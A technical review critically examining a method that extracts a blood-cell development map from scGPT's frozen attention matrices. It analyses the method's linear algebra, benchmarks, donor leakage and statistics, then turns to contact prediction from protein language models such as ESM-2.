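Suppose the coordinate vectors of two anchors are 60 degrees apart and $\beta$ is 4. Sixty degrees is $\pi/3 \approx 1.047$ radians, so the predicted distance is $4 \times 1.047 \approx 4.19$. If the ontology puts the two types four steps apart, the pair adds $0.19^2 \approx 0.04$ to the loss, and an angle of 57.3 degrees would reduce that to zero. If the types were two steps apart, the pair would add about 4.8, and training would pull the vectors closer together. No angle exceeds 180 degrees, so the largest distance the map can represent with this $\beta$ is about 12.6 steps.

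The reconstruction term, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how much of the Stage 1 output is lost when the pseudo-inverse $W_{\text{enc}}^{+}$ expands the ten coordinates back to 2,400 numbers. On its own, this term would select the same ten-dimensional subspace as PCA of the Stage 1 output, so a larger $\alpha$ moves the adaptor closer to PCA and further from the ontology. Kendiukhov gives no values for $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and no gene list or layer boundaries for Stage 1, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose them.

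He trained the adaptor, which he also calls a head, in three ways.

| Version | Training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-trained | 298 anchors | Ontology distances and reconstruction, as above |
| Cell-trained | 6,925 single cells from 23 donors and 34 stages, at most 500 per stage | Ontology distances (weight 1.0), classification of the stage (0.4), preservation of local neighbourhoods (0.1), reconstruction (0.08) |
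| Hybrid | The same single cells | The cell-trained loss plus a penalty for departing from the anchor-trained layout |

Training on single cells for 120 epochs separated closely related types better, such as the CD4 and CD8 kinds of T cell, but loosened the arrangement of the branches. The hybrid is an attempt to get both. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cell}} + \lambda_{\text{topo}} \lVert D(\mu) - D_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{compact}} \sum_s \mathbb{E}_{i \in s} \lVert z_i - \mu_s \rVert^2 ,$$

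where $\mu_s$ is the average position of the cells in stage $s$, $D(\mu)$ is the table of distances between those averages, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the same table from the anchor-trained version. The last term pulls the cells of each stage together.

Kendiukhov tried eight settings of $\lambda_{\text{topo}}$ and picked one from each of two groups, using a score computed on the 616 external anchors. The score combined agreement with the ontology, separation of cell subtypes and clarity of the branches. He did not use the external panel to fit the hybrid's weights, but he did use it to choose the version he benchmarked, so it is not an untouched test set for the hybrid.

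### Stage 3: small readouts

With the adaptor fixed, a separate readout learns each task from labelled cells. A linear readout from ten coordinates has $10 \times 34 + 34 = 374$ parameters for the 34 stages and 11 for a yes-or-no question. A readout with a hidden layer of 64 units has 2,914 parameters for the 34 stages. Kendiukhov's count of 5 to 170 parameters per task matches a smaller map with four coordinates, which he also tested. These counts exclude the adaptor's roughly 26,400 parameters.

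### What the exported matrices are

Kendiukhov describes the matrices $A_{\ell,h}$ as the value-projection weights of scGPT's attention heads, but their shape makes this very unlikely. One head's value projection in scGPT has 512 rows and 64 columns, so its 32,768 numbers would fill 0.13 MB at four bytes each.

The figure of 1,200 is the number of genes in an input, not a dimension of any attention weight. Kendiukhov's study of scGPT's internal features took 3,561,832 gene vectors from 3,000 cells, or about 1,187 per cell. File sizes are also consistent with the stated shape. A 1,200 by 1,200 matrix at four bytes per number takes up 5.76 MB, close to the 5.9 MB of the single-head version of the extracted map. Three such matrices take up 17.28 MB, close to the 17.5 MB of the full version. The small remainders are about the size of the adaptor. The exported object is therefore a table with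 one number for each ordered pair of genes.

Averaged attention is the most likely candidate for the exported object. The table of attention shares that a head computes for each cell has exactly this shape, and averaging it over many cells would give one fixed matrix per head. Kendiukhov could have done this, since he had already scored pairs of genes from scGPT's attention on samples of 200 to 3,000 kidney cells in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026). The wording may also have caused a mix-up, because he calls the exported object "attention weights" in the abstract, and that term usually means the entries of this table, not the weights that the model learned.

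Another possibility is a table computed from the weights alone, without any cells. Let $G$ hold the vectors that scGPT stores for the 1,200 genes, one row of 512 numbers each. The product $G W_Q W_K^{\top} G^{\top}$ is a 1,200 by 1,200 table of matching scores. This would fit Kendiukhov's description of Stage 1 as a direct export from the model's checkpoint, the file of saved weights. But $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each have 64 columns, so the product's rank, the number of independent rows, is at most 64, and a rank-64 compression would copy it exactly. When Kendiukhov compressed the matrix of the best single head to rank 64, the result was significantly worse than the original on five of eight measures. He retrained the adaptor after compression, which could account for some of the difference, but the drop suggests that the original matrix has a rank well above 64. A softmax applied to the product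 would raise its rank, so a table computed without cells remains possible.

The supplement mentions a project repository but doesn't give its address, so the question can't be settled from the paper alone. Someone with the files could mostly answer it in a minute by checking the signs and row sums. Attention shares are never negative, and each row sums to 1, at least if every cell had the same 1,200 genes as input. Learned weights and raw matching scores include both positive and negative entries.

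The answer matters for the claim that Kendiukhov read the map out of frozen weights. If the table comes from the weights alone, the claim is right in substance and only the name of the matrices is wrong. If the table is averaged attention, the weights were still frozen and Stage 1 still used no labels, but the table's numbers would mix what scGPT learned in pretraining with the statistics of the particular cells that went in. This dependence on the cells was large in Kendiukhov's kidney runs. When he kept the 100 strongest targets of each gene and compared runs with different random seeds, the overlap, as a share of all pairs found in either run, was 0.54 to 0.57 with 200 cells and 0.29 to 0.31 with 1,000.

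Kendiukhov also concluded there that attention reflects which genes vary together more than which genes regulate each other. A table of correlations between genes, computed from the same cells without scGPT, might therefore work in Stage 1 too, but he did not test one. Anyone who repeats the extraction with averaged attention should also report which cells they used and exclude cells from the test donors.

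### Stages 1 and 2 are one linear map

Whatever the matrices are, Stage 1 only multiplies $x$ by fixed numbers and subtracts. Placing the two difference matrices side by side gives a single matrix with 1,200 rows and 2,400 columns,

$$M = \left[\,E_1\;;\;\; E_2\,\right], \qquad f(x) = xM .$$

Putting this into the adaptor's equation gives

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\left(M^{\top}x^{\top} - b\right) = \underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}M^{\top}}_{10 \,\times\, 1{,}200}\,x^{\top} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b .$$

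The arccosine appears only in the training loss, so the trained adaptor doesn't use it. For any cell, a table of 12,000 coefficients and ten constants reproduces both stages exactly. At four bytes per number, this takes up 48 kilobytes, far less than the 17.5 MB full version that Kendiukhov later worked on compressing. With a linear readout on top, the whole method is a linear classifier on the expression of 1,200 genes, restricted so that all its class scores depend on the same ten weighted sums. scGPT's attention changes from cell to cell and its layers are nonlinear, but the extracted map keeps neither property.

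Pretraining therefore gives the map no ability that a linear model of expression lacks, since a 10 by 1,200 table trained directly on expression could represent the same solution. Pretraining can only influence which solution training finds, though that influence could be large with so little data. The 298 anchors span at most 298 of the 1,200 directions in gene space. This leaves at least 902 directions unconstrained, so many different tables fit the anchors equally well.

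The influence can be traced through the updates. Let $C = W_{\text{enc}}M^{\top}$ be the combined table, and let $g$ be the gradient of the distance loss with respect to $C$. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, training on expression directly changes the table by $-\eta g$. Training the adaptor on the Stage 1 output changes it by

$$\Delta C = -\eta\, g\, M M^{\top} .$$

The 1,200 by 1,200 matrix $MM^{\top}$ acts as a table of similarities between genes. Suppose two genes each have similarity 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and the second gene is silent in every training anchor. Direct training never changes the second gene's coefficient, but training through $M$ changes it by half as much as the first gene's. The map will then respond sensibly to a new cell that expresses only the second gene if the two genes really behave alike, but wrongly if the similarity is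 spurious. The reconstruction term also favours the directions that $M$ amplifies.

To test whether scGPT supplies a useful preference, one would train the same adaptor with the same loss but replace $M$ with, for example, the identity matrix (which leaves expression unchanged), a random matrix or the correlation table. Kendiukhov's expression baselines instead give the 1,200 values or their principal components to a readout, or train a small network on the readout's labels. None of them fits an adaptor to the ontology.

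### Where the supervision enters

Kendiukhov describes the method as an extracted operator plus a small learned adaptor, not as an export that involves no learning. The learning relies on expert knowledge at several points. Cell-type labels determine which cells form an anchor. The ontology supplies the target distances, a human-made table of at most 561 numbers for 34 stages. The cell-trained version also learns to classify each cell's stage.

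The targets train the adaptor to ignore donor and tissue differences as well as to separate stages. Two anchors of the same stage are zero steps apart, even if they come from different donors and tissues, so training pushes their coordinates towards the same direction. Nothing in PCA's objective discards such differences. Some of the map's ability to carry over to new donors may come from this training, whichever matrix is used in Stage 1.

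A tidy tree on the training anchors is also weak evidence about scGPT, because the loss trains the adaptor to produce one. The test on held-out branches is more informative, since the adaptor has to place a branch whose distances were left out of training. In that test, the correlation between predicted and target distances was 0.38 on the training panel. This is above Kendiukhov's threshold of 0.20 but below the 0.50 he got for held-out donors. A linear map of expression with no pretrained part might also have reached 0.38.

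Supervision also affects the map's best-known score, which measures how well it orders cells in pseudotime. Kendiukhov calculates this score as the rank correlation between the ordering and each stage's depth in the ontology. The adaptor learned its distances from the same ontology, whereas PCA, scVI and the standard pseudotime method Palantir had no access to it.

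## How the extracted map performed and what the tests leave open

### Transfer to other panels

Kendiukhov fitted the map to one set of immune cells and tested it on three others. In the cleanest test, he froze the adaptor, placed the 165 anchors from seven separate cohorts on the map, and compared the distances between them with the number of steps between their cell types in the ontology. The correlation was 0.500, or 0.476 after controlling for donor and tissue. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so the map recovers the broad shape of the tree but gets many of the distances wrong.

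The larger panel had 616 anchors built from Tabula Sapiens cells outside the training set. On this panel, the anchor-trained version scored 0.607, and 0.605 after the same correction. Its trustworthiness was 0.972, above the threshold of 0.80. Some of the difference between the two panels may arise because this panel and the training cells come from the same atlas and share its laboratory methods and cell labels.

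The third panel, of lung cells, failed. Its correlation on held-out branches of the tree was 0.058, below the required 0.20, although its overall correlation was high. An adult lung contains mostly mature immune cells, which may leave too little of the tree to test. Another possible explanation is that the map places a branch well only when training included that branch's distances. The branch of T cells and natural killer cells was the weakest in every configuration he tried. He concludes from the lung result that a high overall correlation doesn't establish transfer.

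### Ordering cells in pseudotime

The main benchmark drew 88 splits from the cells behind the 616 anchors. Each split used 100,000 cells to train the readouts and cells from four other donors to test them. The competing methods were raw expression of the 1,200 genes, PCA, scVI, Palantir, diffusion pseudotime (which orders cells by their distance from a starting cell along a graph of similar cells) and CellTypist, a classifier pretrained on labelled immune cells. For pseudotime, each method ordered the cells of one test donor at a time, and Kendiukhov compared that order with depth in the ontology.

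| Method | Mean correlation, with sign | Mean correlation, ignoring sign | Tests with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, cell-trained | 0.249 | 0.439 | 71.0% |
| Map, hybrid | 0.132 | 0.364 | 64.5% |
| Map, anchor-trained | 0.093 | 0.235 | 65.1% |
| Palantir | −0.049 | 0.331 | 47.3% |
| scVI | −0.103 | 0.274 | 37.6% |
| Raw expression | −0.044 | 0.266 | 37.5% |
| Diffusion pseudotime | −0.089 | 0.261 | 34.9% |
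| PCA | −0.007 | 0.259 | 38.1% |
| CellTypist | −0.064 | 0.253 | 41.5% |

The cell-trained map scores highest with or without the sign. Ignoring the sign, it scores 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the next-best outside method. But a biologist who doesn't already know which cells are immature also needs the direction. With the sign included, the map averages 0.249, and it ordered the cells backwards for 29% of the test donors.

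The 0.249 also slightly overstates the map's performance, because it averages 352 donor tests, four for each split, whereas most competitors have 307. Kendiukhov's paired comparisons put the map 0.194 above PCA, which averages −0.007, and 0.226 above raw expression, which averages −0.044. Both differences imply a fairer score for the map of about 0.18 to 0.19 on the tests that the methods share. The map still wins, but by about 0.06 less than the table suggests.

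Kendiukhov reports corrected p-values as small as $10^{-14}$ for these comparisons, which are far too small. The calculation treats the 88 splits as independent, but only 15 people served as test donors, so each one appears in about 23 splits. Even if the map had done better on all 15 donors, the same kind of test with one value per donor could not have given a p-value below $2/2^{15} \approx 0.00006$. He lists the reuse of donors among his limitations. On another split, with 20,000 training cells, the map's pseudotime score was only 0.011, though two kinds of frozen scGPT embedding did worse, at −0.071 and −0.044.

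A more basic problem is that the adaptor was trained on the same ontology that supplies the correct answers. CellTypist also learned from labelled cells and still scored badly, which partly answers this objection, but it learned only the names of cell types, not how many steps separate them. Kendiukhov grants that ontology distances are a stand-in for developmental distance, since nobody has a true measure of it. Lineage tracing, in which biologists mark a cell and later identify its descendants, would give an ordering independent of the ontology.

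All three versions of the map use the same exported scGPT matrices and learned from the ontology. Yet when the sign is ignored, the anchor-trained version, which passed the transfer test on seven cohorts, has the lowest score in the table, and the cell-trained version has the highest. So neither the scGPT matrices nor access to the ontology guarantees a good ordering of single cells. The gap between 0.235 and 0.439 comes from Kendiukhov training the adaptor on single cells with an extra loss for classifying their stage.

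### Naming and grouping cells

The classification results are mixed. The table below reports balanced accuracy, which is the fraction of cells a method gets right in each class, averaged over classes. "Branch" is a cell's main lineage, and "stage" is a finer developmental step.

| Task and score | Cell-trained map | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw expression) |
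| Branch, macro-F1 | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw expression) |
| Stage, macro-F1 | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |
| CD4 or CD8 T cell, AUROC | 0.867 | 0.858 (hybrid map) |
| Monocyte or macrophage, AUROC | 0.951 | 0.949 (hybrid map) |
| Monocyte or macrophage, balanced accuracy | 0.864 | 0.871 (PCA) |

The first row is a tie. The map has the highest AUROC on the two closely related pairs, CD4 versus CD8 T cells and monocytes versus macrophages, and another version of the map comes second.

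Since the map is linear in expression, a readout on raw expression should do at least as well given enough varied training cells, and on stages it does. The map can do better only where a readout on 1,200 genes fits peculiarities of the training donors. This is likely for CD4 and CD8 T cells, because they differ in few genes and sequencing often misses CD4 RNA. A projection that pools weak evidence from many genes would help there, even if its coefficients didn't come from a foundation model.

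The map does less well without labels for a readout. Kendiukhov clustered 139,357 cells from four test donors and used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the clusters matched the known branches. Raw expression scored 0.393, the hybrid map 0.387, the cell-trained map 0.330 and a frozen scGPT embedding 0.302. On a related measure, adjusted mutual information, the cell-trained map came last of the eight representations, at 0.520 against 0.626 for raw expression. He also tried to recover the branches with Palantir, but 12 of the 32 runs failed and no donor had a result for every method, so he doesn't use it to rank the methods.

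This makes the map a poor choice for exploring a new dataset. It is more useful for someone who has labels and wants a quick classifier for closely related immune cells.

### Against networks on embeddings and on raw expression

The usual way to use a frozen scGPT is to train a classifier on its cell embeddings. Kendiukhov compared this approach with the map over 12 splits. He trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units on the embeddings, and one with a single hidden layer of 64 units on the map's ten coordinates. He also trained networks directly on the expression of the 1,200 genes, the larger with layers of 128 and 64 units.

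| Score | scGPT embedding, three hidden layers | Raw expression, two hidden layers | Map, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.403 | 0.504 | 0.468 |
| CD4 or CD8 T cell, AUROC | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.856 |
| Monocyte or macrophage, AUROC | 0.946 | 0.920 | 0.956 |

The map was significantly better than the embedding network on six of eight scores and worse on none. It beat the larger raw-expression network on three scores, all on the closely related pairs, and lost to it on both stage scores. Kendiukhov concludes that neither a better probe on scGPT's embeddings nor a small network trained on expression can explain the map's advantage.

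The embedding network may be a weak baseline, because a deep readout seems to hurt stage classification in particular. On the split with 20,000 training cells, a simple readout from the same averaged embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 0.593 on stages, while the network reached 0.403 over the 12 splits. These two numbers are only roughly comparable because the splits differ. Replacing the map's linear readout with one that had a hidden layer also lowered its stage scores. With simple readouts on both sides, the averaged embedding scored slightly higher on branches (0.880 against 0.866), and the map scored higher on stages (0.610 against 0.593) and on CD4 and CD8 T cells (0.890 against 0.825). None of these differences was significant after correction, and each score came from at most four donors.

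The adaptor also had a head start over both networks, because it had learned from stage labels and ontology distances before the benchmark began. The networks learned each task from that task's labels alone.

Kendiukhov's claim that the map needs about 1,000 times fewer trained parameters doesn't hold up. For the 34 stages, the embedding network has 174,690 parameters. Dividing that by the 170 in the four-coordinate map's linear readout gives 1,028, but this leaves out the adaptor. With the adaptor's weights and offsets included, the version in the table above has a total of

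$$24{,}000 + 2{,}400 + 2{,}914 = 29{,}314,$$

about one-sixth of the embedding network's total. The same adaptor serves every task, so the ratio improves as tasks accumulate. For the four tasks in the benchmark (taking seven branches), the map needs about 32,000 parameters and the embedding networks about 693,000, a ratio of about 22.

His claim about speed is sounder, though the size of the speedup depends on what one counts. The 12 splits took 205 seconds with the map and 7,074 with the embeddings, or 34.5 times as long. But 5,164 of those 7,074 seconds went to running the cells through scGPT, which a laboratory needs to do only once for any number of tasks. Without that step, the ratio is about 9.

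### Shrinking the map

The full version of the map uses three averaged matrices. To test whether fewer would do, Kendiukhov scored all 96 attention heads separately on the 616-anchor panel and refitted the adaptor for the best of them. The head he chose, head 5 of layer 2, reached a correlation of 0.634 with the ontology distances after correction for donor and tissue, compared with 0.605 for the full anchor-trained map.

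| Version | Size | Scores significantly worse than the starting version (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Three averaged matrices | 17.5 MB | |
| One head | 5.9 MB | 0 |
| One head, reduced to rank 64 | 0.73 MB | 5 |
| One head, reduced to rank 32 | 0.37 MB | 6 |
| 16 components with 60 input and 60 output genes each | 0.12 MB | 7 |

The five best heads in Kendiukhov's scan came from three different layers and scored between 0.610 and 0.636, with the highest score from a head in the first layer. These results fit poorly with his interpretation of the single-head result as evidence that one small part of scGPT carries the essential computation. If one head held a special circuit for blood development, it should score clearly higher than the rest. Near-equal scores from heads in different layers look more like a signal that many matrices pass on, perhaps because the expression values already contain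 it.

The sizes are also a poor measure of how complicated the map is, since any trained ten-coordinate version reduces to a 48-kilobyte table of coefficients. The smallest compressed version is larger than that table, at about 125 kilobytes, and performs no better than the baselines. Because Kendiukhov retrained the adaptor each time, the compression experiments measure how well a newly trained adaptor works when it starts from a poorer matrix.

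He could inspect the rank-64 version component by component. It is a sum of 64 components, each of which reads one weighted combination of genes and writes to another. He deleted one component at a time, kept the readouts fixed and added up the losses in accuracy over all tasks. Four components accounted for 66.2% of the total loss. By his marker-gene analysis, one tracks monocytes and macrophages, one contrasts B cells with T and natural killer cells, one contrasts granulocytes with T and natural killer cells, and one separates monocytes and macrophages from granulocytes.

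Some of that concentration follows from the method. The components come from a singular value decomposition, which orders them by size, and the four that matter most appear from their numbering to be the largest. Deleting the largest components of a matrix usually does the most damage. The four components also pick out the biology one would expect from the strongest differences in expression among blood cells, so PCA of the raw data might find similar groupings.

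The four components are also not enough by themselves. Keeping only those four lowered balanced accuracy on branches from 0.820 to 0.572, and on stages from 0.435 to 0.191. Kendiukhov describes the pattern across subsets as task-specialised circuitry, but the subset scores probably reflect the fixed readouts as well as the components. With three of the four components in place, the AUROC for telling monocytes from macrophages was 0.381, which is worse than chance and suggests that the readout was receiving inputs unlike those it learned from.

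He also moved points across the map. Pushing stem-cell anchors in the myeloid direction (towards granulocytes, monocytes and macrophages) raised the share that landed among myeloid types from 0 to 1.00, and pushing them towards red blood cells raised the corresponding share from 0 to 0.727. Pushing CD4 T cells towards CD8 didn't work. These interventions and the deletions change only the extracted map, so they don't show whether scGPT's own predictions depend on the developmental layout.

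### The map of cell communication

To test whether the method works outside blood development, Kendiukhov built a second map, of communication between cells. Its target distances came from OmniPath, a curated database of signalling links, and from summaries of scGPT's attention between signalling molecules and their receptors. If those summaries helped define the target, some of the later agreement is circular, because scGPT's attention is being compared with itself.

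On the training panel, the second map beat the first two principal components by 0.054 in correlation. On a new immune panel, its correlation with the target was 0.909, but two principal components did better by 0.074. Kendiukhov counted this as a failure under his rules. He then revised the training in several versions, numbered up to 11, and tested them on the same external panel. In the runs he lists, the margin over PCA went from −0.091 to −0.020, −0.006, +0.003, −0.002 and finally +0.006.

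The final version has a correlation of 0.983, compared with 0.977 for PCA. PCA is so close to the maximum that the test can hardly show a benefit from any other method. Kendiukhov stresses that the training used no data from the external panel. But revising a method until its score on a panel turns positive also uses the panel, and a margin of 0.006 is small enough for that to matter.

His negative controls on the first external test are more worrying. He replaced the chosen gene pairs with random pairs with equally long paths in the database. About 37% of these random draws correlated with the target as well as the real pairs did, and about 98% had at least as good a margin over PCA. On classification, the two-dimensional map had a macro-F1 of 0.482, against 0.464 for two principal components and 0.531 for six. Kendiukhov treats the communication map as secondary evidence and calls its classification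 results mixed. The map is very weak support for the claim that the extraction works in general.

### Shared donors and cells that scGPT had already processed

The 616-anchor panel excludes the training cells but not other cells from the same people, and the donor counts suggest that nearly all of the test donors also supplied training cells. The second version of Tabula Sapiens covers 24 donors. The cell-trained adaptor learned from cells of 23 donors, and the test panel has 21. If both sets come from those 24 people, at least 20 of the 21 test donors were also in the adaptor's training data. By the same reasoning, so were at least 14 of the benchmark's 15 test donors.

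The "donor holdout" therefore applies to the readouts but barely to the adaptor, which was trained on labelled cells from almost every test donor. Donors differ in their genes, age and health, and samples differ in handling. An adaptor trained on a donor's labelled cells can learn to ignore the differences specific to that donor, which may partly explain why the cell-trained version beat methods that learned nothing from the test donors. The seven-cohort panel avoids this problem, assuming its donors are separate from the atlas, and the correlation was lower on that panel. There are no equivalent benchmark scores for it.

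Some of the test cells may have been in scGPT's pretraining data, since Kedzierska and colleagues found Tabula Sapiens in the pretraining corpus. But the first version of the atlas had 15 donors, and the Tabula Sapiens Consortium described the second in a 2024 preprint, after scGPT's release in 2023. The test panel has 21 donors, so at least six must come from the later version, and their cells were probably new to scGPT.

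Pretraining used no developmental labels, so it can't have exposed scGPT to the ontology, but it could have fitted the model's weights to these donors' particular gene statistics. The evidence on whether such prior exposure helps is mixed. Kedzierska and colleagues found that scGPT did not consistently beat simpler methods at separating cell types on datasets from its pretraining corpus. Its embeddings did score higher than scVI and Harmony, a standard method for aligning batches, at mixing cells from different batches on the two complex datasets, both of which were in the corpus. They say they can't tell whether prior exposure caused this.

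The second of those datasets was a collection of immune cells, so cells from another laboratory may not be new to scGPT either. For the benchmark, it would be easy to test whether exposure matters by comparing the map's scores on early and late donors. The test donors in one split were TSP10, TSP14, TSP17 and TSP26. If the numbers follow the order of collection, the first two belong to the original release and the other two to the later one.

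### Choices made with the test panel in view

Kendiukhov picked the hybrid versions and the best single head by their scores on the 616-anchor panel. The benchmark cells also come from this panel, so the hybrid and single-head results are probably somewhat too good. The effect is limited because the cell-trained version, which the hybrid selection doesn't affect, has the pseudotime lead, and because the five best heads are so close that picking a different one would have changed the correlation by at most 0.026.

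The search that produced the blood map raises a similar concern on a larger scale. The map was hypothesis 65, with a p-value of 0.0005. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of hypotheses, gives $65 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.033$. This is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the result would no longer pass with 100 or more hypotheses. The right number of hypotheses is hard to determine because the agents also varied the features and the fitting method within each idea. For comparison, Kendiukhov (2026) tested 183 hypotheses in a separate screen of scGPT, reported in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*. However, 0.0005 may be the smallest p-value possible with the number of shuffles used for the map, so the true p-value may be much lower.

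Kendiukhov's defence is that he fixed the thresholds before looking at any panel, that the paired hypothesis 66 failed, and that the map then passed on new data. The third point is the strongest, because a chance finding from a large search would be unlikely to give a correlation of 0.476 on seven other cohorts. The screening therefore doesn't plausibly explain the result. A weaker possibility remains, that the map transfers because related blood cells have similar expression in every cohort.

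### What scGPT's matrices contribute

Kendiukhov did not fit the same adaptor to the identity matrix, a random matrix, a table of gene correlations or the matrices of an untrained scGPT, so none of his tests isolates scGPT's contribution.

Kendiukhov's results hint both for and against a special role for scGPT. The losses at rank 64 suggest that the content of the matrix matters, but cutting the rank of a correlation table might cause similar losses. The large effect of training the adaptor and the near-equal scores of heads from different layers count against a special role. Kendiukhov has also found that Geneformer's attention scores predict the effects of turning genes down no better than ordinary correlations between genes do, which makes the correlation table the most important substitute to try.

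At about 100 seconds a fit, testing the four substitutes with five random seeds each would take little more than half an hour. If the correlation table worked as well as scGPT's matrices, the map would still be a fast and fairly accurate classifier for immune cells, but it could not be credited to pretraining. No other group appears to have repeated the extraction, and an exact repeat would be difficult without Kendiukhov's code because he left some settings unstated.

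## Structure found inside protein and DNA models

Nobody yet knows how much of Kendiukhov's blood map came from pretraining. The evidence is stronger for protein sequence models, because researchers have checked what they read out of them against thousands of structures measured in the laboratory.

### Protein contacts in attention maps

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. A contact map is a table that records which pairs touch, with one row and one column for each position in the chain. Two positions usually count as touching if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other.

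Biologists have long predicted contacts, the pairs of positions that touch in a folded protein, by comparing related sequences. If a mutation at one position weakens a contact, a mutation at the other can restore it, so touching positions tend to change together across related proteins. Researchers line up the related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment and fit a Potts model to it. The model has a 20 by 20 table of couplings for every pair of positions, with one coupling for each combination of amino acids, and pairs with strong couplings are likely contacts. Each protein family needs its own alignment and Potts model.

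Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, predicted contacts from a single frozen network instead. ESM-1b, the predecessor of ESM-2, has 650 million weights and 660 attention heads. For each protein, every head produces a table of attention shares with the same shape as a contact map. Rao and colleagues made each table symmetric, subtracted the background level of its rows and columns, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether two residues touch from their 660 attention values. The regression has 661 parameters, and a penalty on their size left 102 heads contributing to the prediction. They fitted the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842.

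The table gives the precision, which is the share of real contacts among the $L$ highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart in a protein of length $L$.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gremlin (a Potts model), same sequences as ESM-1b | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 39.3% |
| TAPE, an early protein transformer, regression on 20 proteins | 11.2% |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, regression on 20 proteins | 13.2% |
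| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of ten heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression on 1 protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression on 20 proteins | 41.1% |

The rows for the weaker networks matter most for judging what pretraining contributed. The same regression on the same 20 proteins found few contacts in TAPE or the small ESM-1, so the regression did not work out the contacts by itself. Precision also rose steadily during pretraining as the network got better at predicting hidden amino acids. When Rao and colleagues trained the regression on Gremlin's predictions instead of laboratory structures, its precision still reached 39.9%.

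One protein can be enough to fit the regression because a chain of 200 amino acids has about 19,000 pairs at least six positions apart, far more than the regression has parameters. However, the result depends on which protein is used. Across 100 regressions, each fitted on one protein, the mean was 35.6% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With 20 proteins, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points.

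### The categorical Jacobian

Even a method that uses only 20 proteins needs labels for them. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, removed that need with a method called the categorical Jacobian. It changes one amino acid at a time and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. For a protein $X$ of length $L$, it works as follows:

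1. Run $X$ through the frozen model and keep $f(X)$, the table of scores for each of the 20 amino acids at each position.
2. Put amino acid $a$ at position $i$, run the model again and subtract the original scores:
$$J[i,a,j,b] = f\big(X^{\,i\to a}\big)[j,b] - f(X)[j,b].$$
Doing this for every position and amino acid takes about $19L$ runs, or 5,700 for a protein of 300 amino acids.
3. Centre the values on their averages, and average $J[i,a,j,b]$ with $J[j,b,i,a]$ so that the order of the two positions makes no difference.
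4. Reduce the 20 by 20 block for each pair to one number, $c_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J[i,a,j,b]^2}$.
5. Subtract the background, which is the total of row $i$ times the total of column $j$, divided by the total of the whole table. If the two totals are 10 and 8 and the whole table adds up to 400, the correction is 0.2. Without it, a position that affects everything would appear to touch everything.

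A Potts model shows why this should find contacts. Its score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ is a constant plus the couplings to the other positions, $h_j(b) + \sum_{i \neq j} W[i,x_i,j,b]$. Changing position $i$ from $x_i$ to $a$ changes the score by $W[i,a,j,b] - W[i,x_i,j,b]$. The second term is the same for every $a$, so centring removes it and leaves the coupling table. The same steps applied to ESM-2 give a table that researchers can compare directly with a Potts model's couplings.

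Zhang and colleagues tested 1,431 proteins and measured precision among the top $L/2$ long-range pairs. ESM-2 with 3 billion weights scored 0.80, a linear coupling model fitted to alignments scored 0.67, and a contact readout trained on known structures scored 0.87. The Jacobian also provides better evidence than a probe does that the model uses these pairings, because it measures changes in the model's own output.

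The test proteins favoured the method, however, because each had more than 1,000 relatives in its alignment and ESM-2 had probably trained on many of them. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) repeated the comparison on 29 proteins whose structures became public after ESM-2's pretraining data and that have no close relative in the UniRef50 sequence database. Only 56 of 553 recent proteins passed that filter, and a length limit then removed some of those. With the 650-million-weight ESM-2, the Jacobian's precision was 0.733 on 200 of the original proteins and 0.369 on the 29 new ones. An unweighted average of ten attention heads, chosen on ten other labelled proteins, reached 0.459 on the new proteins and needed one run of the model instead of thousands.

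Thorstenson treats the fall of 30 to 36 points as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the pretraining data, because the new proteins may simply be harder. Still, the larger ESM-2 beat the 650-million-weight version by 2.8 points on the old proteins but by only 0.4 on the new ones, so some of the larger models' advantage probably comes from memorizing particular protein families.

### Folding physics or remembered motifs

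Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 predicts contacts by storing couplings between short motifs that recur in many protein families. They considered two other explanations, that the model learned the physics of folding or that it stores one set of couplings for each family.

Evidence against the idea that ESM-2 learned the physics of protein folding comes from 18 shortened proteins. Cells can join the pieces of a gene's RNA in different ways, and some of the resulting proteins lack part of a folded domain. One form of human myoglobin lacks two of its helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, placed the rest of the chain within 0.81 ångströms of its position in the complete protein. This exposes water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices would have covered, so the shortened chain probably would not keep that shape. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments of related sequences,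 made the same error. Nobody has measured the true structures of these shortened proteins, so the argument rests on general knowledge of what makes proteins stable.

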